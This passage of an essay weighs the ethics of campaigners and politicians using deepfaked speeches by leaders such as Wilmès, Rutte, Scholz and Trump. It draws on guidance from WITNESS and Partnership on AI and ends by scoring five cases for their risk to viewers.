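The most ambitious defence is that a fake speech shows people what leadership could look like, because they hear a prime minister ask for measures that a report can only list. Mommers complained that the Dutch government's main climate campaign, "Everyone does something", left the problem to citizens. He quoted the Belgian politician Bruno Tobback, who remarked in 2007 that almost every politician knew what to do about the climate but none knew how to get elected afterwards. KlimaatRutte was an attempt to solve that problem, since people who shared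 the speech would show the real Rutte that he had support.

An actor playing an unnamed prime minister could do that too, and Extinction Rebellion's activists read the Wilmès speech in their own voices. Using a real leader's face also suggests that this particular leader might do it. The makers also decide what counts as leadership. KlimaatRutte gives up the pursuit of endless growth, but a prime minister who told voters that growth pays for the dikes might also be showing leadership.

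Defenders can also appeal to tradition, since cartoonists and impersonators have always invented lines for politicians. Remko Vrijdag played Rutte on television long before anyone gave him Rutte's face, but viewers could see that he was an actor. In *How Sora 2 Mainstreams the Collapse Between Irony and Information*, anlen and Cizek argue that satire worked because audiences knew what was real, and that generated video is eroding that knowledge. The tradition is also a weaker defense of a solemn speech that ridicules nobody.

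*Deepfake Tools of the Trade* (Ajder and Glick, 2021) describes a closer precedent, the art installation *In Event of Moon Disaster*, which shows a deepfake of Richard Nixon reading the speech his administration had prepared in case the Apollo 11 astronauts were stranded on the moon. Visitors watch it in a replica of a period living room, and the installation reveals that the video is fake, but someone who sees a clip online lacks that context.

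A more practical argument is that these videos reach many people who would never open a climate report but will watch a prime minister for two minutes. The Wilmès video set a record for its makers. However, much of that reach comes from surprise at an apparent announcement, which also misleads people. An undisclosed fake would probably reach even more viewers, so if reach were enough to justify these videos, it would also justify outright deception.

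The last defence is that an openly fake speech deceives nobody. Hurt and Skeet (2025) reply in *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* that a disclaimer on a lie only documents the deception. That goes too far, because a story that everyone knows to be fiction is not a lie. A better reply is that a speech is openly fake only if viewers understand that it is fake, and makers control only what they announce. In the experiments on labels, many people missed them, and some who believed a warning still relied on the video. The artist Stephanie Lepp welcomes this influence. She told Ajder and Glick's colleagues that viewers can know a video is fake and "it will still influence or move you". An advocate who agrees with her can't also claim that disclosure makes the video harmless.

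### What critics argue

A prime minister's words carry weight because voters chose her government and she can act on what she says. Campaigners who fabricate her speech borrow that weight without winning an election or persuading her, unless viewers know the speech is fiction. Those viewers give it no official weight, so the campaigners borrow only her fame, as any cartoonist does. With viewers who don't know, the campaigners are using an endorsement they failed to get.

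The speech also attributes a commitment to a politician, who must then answer for it. A viewer who believed that Anthony Albanese had backed a complete ban on gambling advertising, and never saw the correction, may later conclude that he broke his word. Denying the speech causes trouble too. If Olaf Scholz denies having announced an attempt to ban the AfD, reporters will ask whether he intends one, and will report it if he refuses to comment.

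Advocates can fairly reply that their job is to force leaders to take a position, as petitions and parliamentary questions do. But a fake speech gives the leader's answer before she does, and she then has to disown it.

#### Does a leader own her voice?

In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, the philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick (2026) objects to unauthorised deepfakes even when they are labelled and harm nobody. He argues that people have an interest in being the only source of the actions presented as theirs. He compares such deepfakes to a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B £50, and B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for that sum. The amount is correct, but B has still wronged A by making a decision that was A's to make. Admitting the forgery would not make it permissible, and Kirkpatrick thinks a watermark or disclaimer does not make an unauthorised deepfake permissible either.

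This would make the Wilmès video wrong even if every Belgian had recognised it as fiction. Kirkpatrick still allows an animator to draw a crude caricature of a politician, because the animator interprets the politician through his own skill. A deepfake instead processes the politician's face and voice as raw material for a new performance.

The argument is strongest for private people and sexual images, where Kirkpatrick develops it, though he admits that some readers will not share his intuition about a deepfake that nobody else ever sees. It is harder to extend to a head of government. By this argument, Vrijdag's impression of Rutte would be permissible on television but wrong once software had added Rutte's face, even if both audiences understood it equally well. A forged cheque is presented as binding the person who appears to have signed it, whereas a clearly labelled speech is not presented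 as binding anyone. The rule would also forbid satirical deepfakes of dictators, who will never consent. Kirkpatrick gives advocates a good reason to try an actor or a drawing first, but he does not show that a public official's wish to control her image always outweighs the value of comment on how she governs.

#### What if everyone did it?

If every lobby and party published a weekly AI-generated speech by the prime minister, nobody could learn from a clip what she stood for. An advocate who publishes such a speech relies on others not doing the same, much as a liar relies on most people telling the truth.

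The answer depends on which practice we imagine everyone adopting. If everyone published fictions that viewers could recognise, the public would lose little. People could still learn a minister's position from votes in parliament and official statements, as they can now despite thousands of editorial cartoons. But recordings would soon be useless as evidence if everyone published realistic fake speeches whose notices disappeared in copying. The objection therefore condemns the second practice, even though, as the figures on reach suggest, a single video does very little damage to general trust.

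### Would the makers accept it from their opponents?

One way to test the appeal to a good cause is to ask whether the same method would be acceptable for the opposing side. An oil lobby could hire a lawyer and an actor and make a deepfake of Rutte abandoning the Dutch climate targets. It could change the office, add a spoken denial and credits, and publish accurate figures on what the targets cost. If De Correspondent's supporters would accept this, they are defending the method consistently. If they object, they need a reason other than the policy. The accuracy of their own facts is not enough, because the lobby's figures are accurate too and neither set of facts settles which policy to choose.

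The Scholz speech does badly on this test. Few people who enjoyed it would defend a deepfake by AfD supporters in which a chancellor announced a ban on a left-wing party and asked the public to send in evidence about its members.

David Pocock does better, because he made his fakes to argue that nobody should be free to make them, and the bill he later introduced would apply to videos like his own. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia went further and announced that he would not use deepfakes, after the campaign of his Republican opponent, Mike Collins, used one to make him appear to say that he had seen a farm only on Instagram. Hurt and Skeet praise the decision, though it leaves him without a tool that his opponent can still use.

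Two hardened campaigns might accept deception from each other, so the swap can miss the harm to voters who are misled. A second test is whether someone who shares the cause and believed the video would mind learning it was fake. A Belgian climate activist who spent an evening celebrating the prime minister's conversion probably would.

### Does the leader's power matter?

In October 2025 a video circulated in which the British MP George Freeman appeared to leave the Conservatives for Reform UK. Police in Norfolk first treated it as a possible false communications offence, then decided that it did not meet the legal test, according to LabourList's *AI deception is a threat to democracy*. Because Freeman is a backbencher, most voters don't know his voice or opinions well enough to doubt such a clip, and his denial will get less news coverage than a prime minister's would.

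The usual view is that powerful people must put up with more use of their likeness without their consent. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), in *From Principles to Practices*, advise satirists weighing consent to consider the target's power, whether the target is a public figure, and what unintended harm might follow. They cite the human rights organisation WITNESS, which notes that democracies with a tradition of free speech generally give people whose conduct is of public concern less control over their likeness.

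But believing a fake also does more harm when the person depicted is powerful. A fake chancellor can appear to take official action, such as starting proceedings against a party, in a way that a fake backbencher cannot. As a politician's power grows, their own complaint weakens and the public's grows stronger. Mocking a head of government is therefore easy to defend, because hardly anyone believes the mockery, but a realistic fake announcement by the same person is among the hardest cases.

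The maker's power matters as well. Hurt and Skeet observe that satire was supposed to check the powerful, but that politicians now use it to exert power. Their examples include Donald Trump's fake of Schumer beside a colleague in a sombrero. A climate group that fakes a prime minister is at least targeting someone more powerful than itself.

### If the politician agrees

A politician who consents to being imitated can no longer object, but viewers have as much reason to object as before. In January 2026 Fannie Mae, the government-controlled company that buys mortgages from American banks, released a one-minute ad narrated by a clone of Trump's voice. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *An AI-generated version of Trump’s voice is used in ad* that the administration had given permission and that the video carried a disclaimer. The voice promised an "all new Fannie Mae", and the ad said the company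 would work with banks to approve more homebuyers.

Since Trump authorised the words, he has to answer for the promise as if he had read it aloud. D'Innocenzio pointed out that Trump had complained about Joe Biden's aides using an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. The comparison fits Kirkpatrick's cheque well, because a mechanical signature is a forgery unless the signer authorised it, and Kirkpatrick accepts deepfakes only if the person depicted authorised them.

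Trump reposted the ad in September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections. The X version had a small disclaimer that the audio was AI-generated and used with permission. According to The Daily Beast, the disclaimer was missing when he shared the ad on Truth Social, his own network. Viewers there could have been wrong only about whether he had spoken the message, not about whether he backed it, which is a much smaller error than the one the Wilmès video caused. Still, Raw Story's *'Impeach': Eye-opening disclaimer spotted in new Trump ad bragging about 'American dream'* (2026) quotes the political writer Gabe Fleisher, who asked why the ad's makers hadn't just had Trump say the words, a good question for a one-minute script.

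South Korea provides an earlier and more elaborate example. For the presidential election of March 2022, the company DeepBrain AI built an avatar of Yoon Suk-yeol, the conservative candidate and eventual winner, from 20 hours of recordings, and the avatar answered voters' questions in videos, according to *AI for President*. Inquirer's *Deepfake democracy* reports that its creators wanted to make a middle-aged establishment candidate cool. The disclosure was prominent, since the avatar opened by introducing itself as "AI Yoon Suk-yeol", according to The Korea Herald's *AI spokesman, avatars enter election campaigns* (2021).

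Łabuz and Strnad (2025) argue in *Political Advertising With the Use of Deep Fakes* that AI avatars of politicians can damage public debate even when they are authorised and disclosed. They judge the avatars by the three functions that political theorists assign to deliberation: informing opinion, fostering mutual respect and including everyone. Deepfakes let politicians alter their characteristic features and hide weak performances, which harms the first two functions. Łabuz and Strnad concede that deepfakes may draw more people into politics, particularly by overcoming language barriers.

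The criticism that authorised clones flatter politicians can't apply equally to every clone, since speechwriters and teleprompters flatter politicians too. It is convincing for an avatar that answers questions, because voters learn how the staff would answer, not how the candidate thinks under pressure. It is weak when a cloned voice delivers a minister's own speech in Turkish or Tamil. The Fannie Mae ad falls in between, since Trump could easily have read it himself, but advertisements don't show anyone thinking under pressure.

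In 2026 Pawelec and Łabuz also rejected the term "softfake" for deepfakes that promote a candidate or party. They consider flattering depictions manipulative too, and fear that a gentle name will make the public and politicians indifferent to them.

Consent can also be too broad to mean much. With twenty hours of recordings, a campaign team can make a candidate's clone say anything, and a candidate who approves the clone may never see the scripts. D-ID, an AI video company, did better when it recreated victims of domestic violence for an awareness project. Leibowicz and Cardona report that it let the victims' families help write the scripts. An advocate with a willing minister should likewise get the minister's approval for the script and the final cut.

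Using a politician's own words does not remove the need for consent. During Poland's 2023 election campaign, the opposition party Civic Platform used AI to make Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's voice read out texts he had written. The party took the sentences out of context and did not mention the cloning, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *The use of AI in electoral campaigns and its danger for democracy*. Although the words were his, Morawiecki could object that he had never chosen to say them aloud, and viewers could object that they had mistaken an AI-generated reading for a real recording.

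### What the existing guidance covers

The best-known study of satirical deepfakes is *Just Joking!* (2021), by WITNESS and the Open Documentary Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It examines more than 70 cases, and WITNESS's *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released* warns that some makers use comedy as "both a sword and a shield", attacking vulnerable groups and then claiming to be joking. The study offers more questions than rules. Its Spanish summary, WITNESS and MIT Open Documentary Lab's *¡Es broma!* (2021), asks whether a deepfake of a powerful person needs that person's consent, whether deepfakes should require consent when other parody doesn't because they are more realistic, and whether makers should have to label every deepfake.

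Artists who make these videos disagree about how to label them. Lepp put watermarks on *Deep Reckonings* and disclaimers at the beginning and end. Bill Posters, whose installation *Spectre* has fake celebrities boasting about harvesting people's data, prefers no introductory text because he thinks it weakens the videos. In their study, Ajder and Glick observe that an explicit label may neutralise satire, while a subtle one may mislead viewers or moderators. Lepp's approach suits advocates better, because a serious speech about sea levels has no satire for a label to neutralise.

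Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) comes closer to a set of rules, though it is voluntary and the organisation, a coalition of companies, media and civil society groups, does not audit anyone. It lists satire among the responsible uses and recommends that makers explain how they obtained consent, except for "reasonable artistic, satirical, or expressive ends". Its recommendation that makers disclose synthetic elements has no such exception, and applies especially where not knowing would change how people perceive the material, as with a fabricated ministerial address.

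Boucher, a writer and satirist, finds this hard to reconcile with parody. He points to the brief The Onion filed with the Supreme Court in support of Anthony Novak, the Ohio man arrested over his fake police page. The Onion argued that parody has to fool people briefly before they get the joke. That is a fair point about a headline, which takes a few seconds to read, but a two-minute speech that reveals the joke only at the end fools everyone who stops watching early.

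Leibowicz and Cardona, who reviewed 11 case studies for Partnership on AI, recommend disclosure by default, even for art, in a form that suits the work. They cite the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, which used AI to disguise persecuted gay people and put a faint halo around their heads. A halo stays in every excerpt, but it only works if viewers know what it means. The Partnership's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* concludes that disclosure will fail without that understanding. WITNESS (2023) also supports relying on disclosure, because no clear line separates satire from malice and a notice works whatever the maker intended.

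Neither organisation has a rule specifically for a serious speech made for a good cause. The exception for "expressive ends" would probably excuse the makers of such a speech from seeking consent, and most of the political harms the Partnership lists concern voters and candidates.

LabourList's proposed test, which would apply to such a speech, is whether the median voter believes the politician really said it. This is far too lenient, since a video could deceive 49% of voters and still pass. LabourList also suggests that a video is already a problem if viewers wonder for even a second whether it is real, which would rule out much good parody.

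### Five cases scored

The scores below are judgements based on the facts given earlier. They run from 0 to 2, and a higher score always means less risk to viewers. So a script scores well if its words would make people suspicious, and timing scores well if no vote, emergency or pending decision makes a false belief more dangerous.

| Video | Recognisable as fake | Disclosure survives clipping | Script raises suspicion | Timing | Little harm if believed |
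|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump on the Paris agreement, 2018 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wilmès on Covid-19 and nature, 2020 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| KlimaatRutte, 2021 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scholz on the AfD, first version, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Albanese and Dutton on gambling ads, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Scholz speech scores 0 for harm because it asked viewers to inform on their colleagues. Good timing can't make up for that, so adding up the rows would be a mistake.

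Of these cases, the Flemish social democrats' fake Trump video did the least harm, even though few people could hear its disclaimer. Belgians who believed it were wrong only about what a foreign president advised, and nobody in Belgium had to follow his advice. Advocates who want to depict a leader can do considerably less harm by choosing one who does not govern their audience.

Timing is the weakest part of the case for the Wilmès video. During a lockdown, people depended on the prime minister's addresses to know what they were allowed to do, so a false one could have confused them about much more than climate policy. The activists would have done better to release it in another month, although their whole point was the link with the pandemic.

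Pocock's demonstration could hardly score well on recognisability. He could have lowered the harm by making the two leaders announce something trivial, but that would have separated the stunt from his campaign against gambling ads. Brad Thomas's demonstration to a room of Georgia legislators carried less risk.

KlimaatRutte is the only one of the five without a 0, but it has no 2 either. Its altered office earned it a 1 for disclosure that survives clipping. None of the five makers is known to have kept a plain notice on screen throughout, as Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York did in an attack ad. The ad showed a fake Zohran Mamdani taking 52% of the Halloween sweets on offer, a joke about his tax policy, under a large disclaimer. LabourList thought the ad might have crossed into deceit if the disclaimer had appeared only at the end, which is where the Flemish party and De Correspondent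 put their spoken denials.
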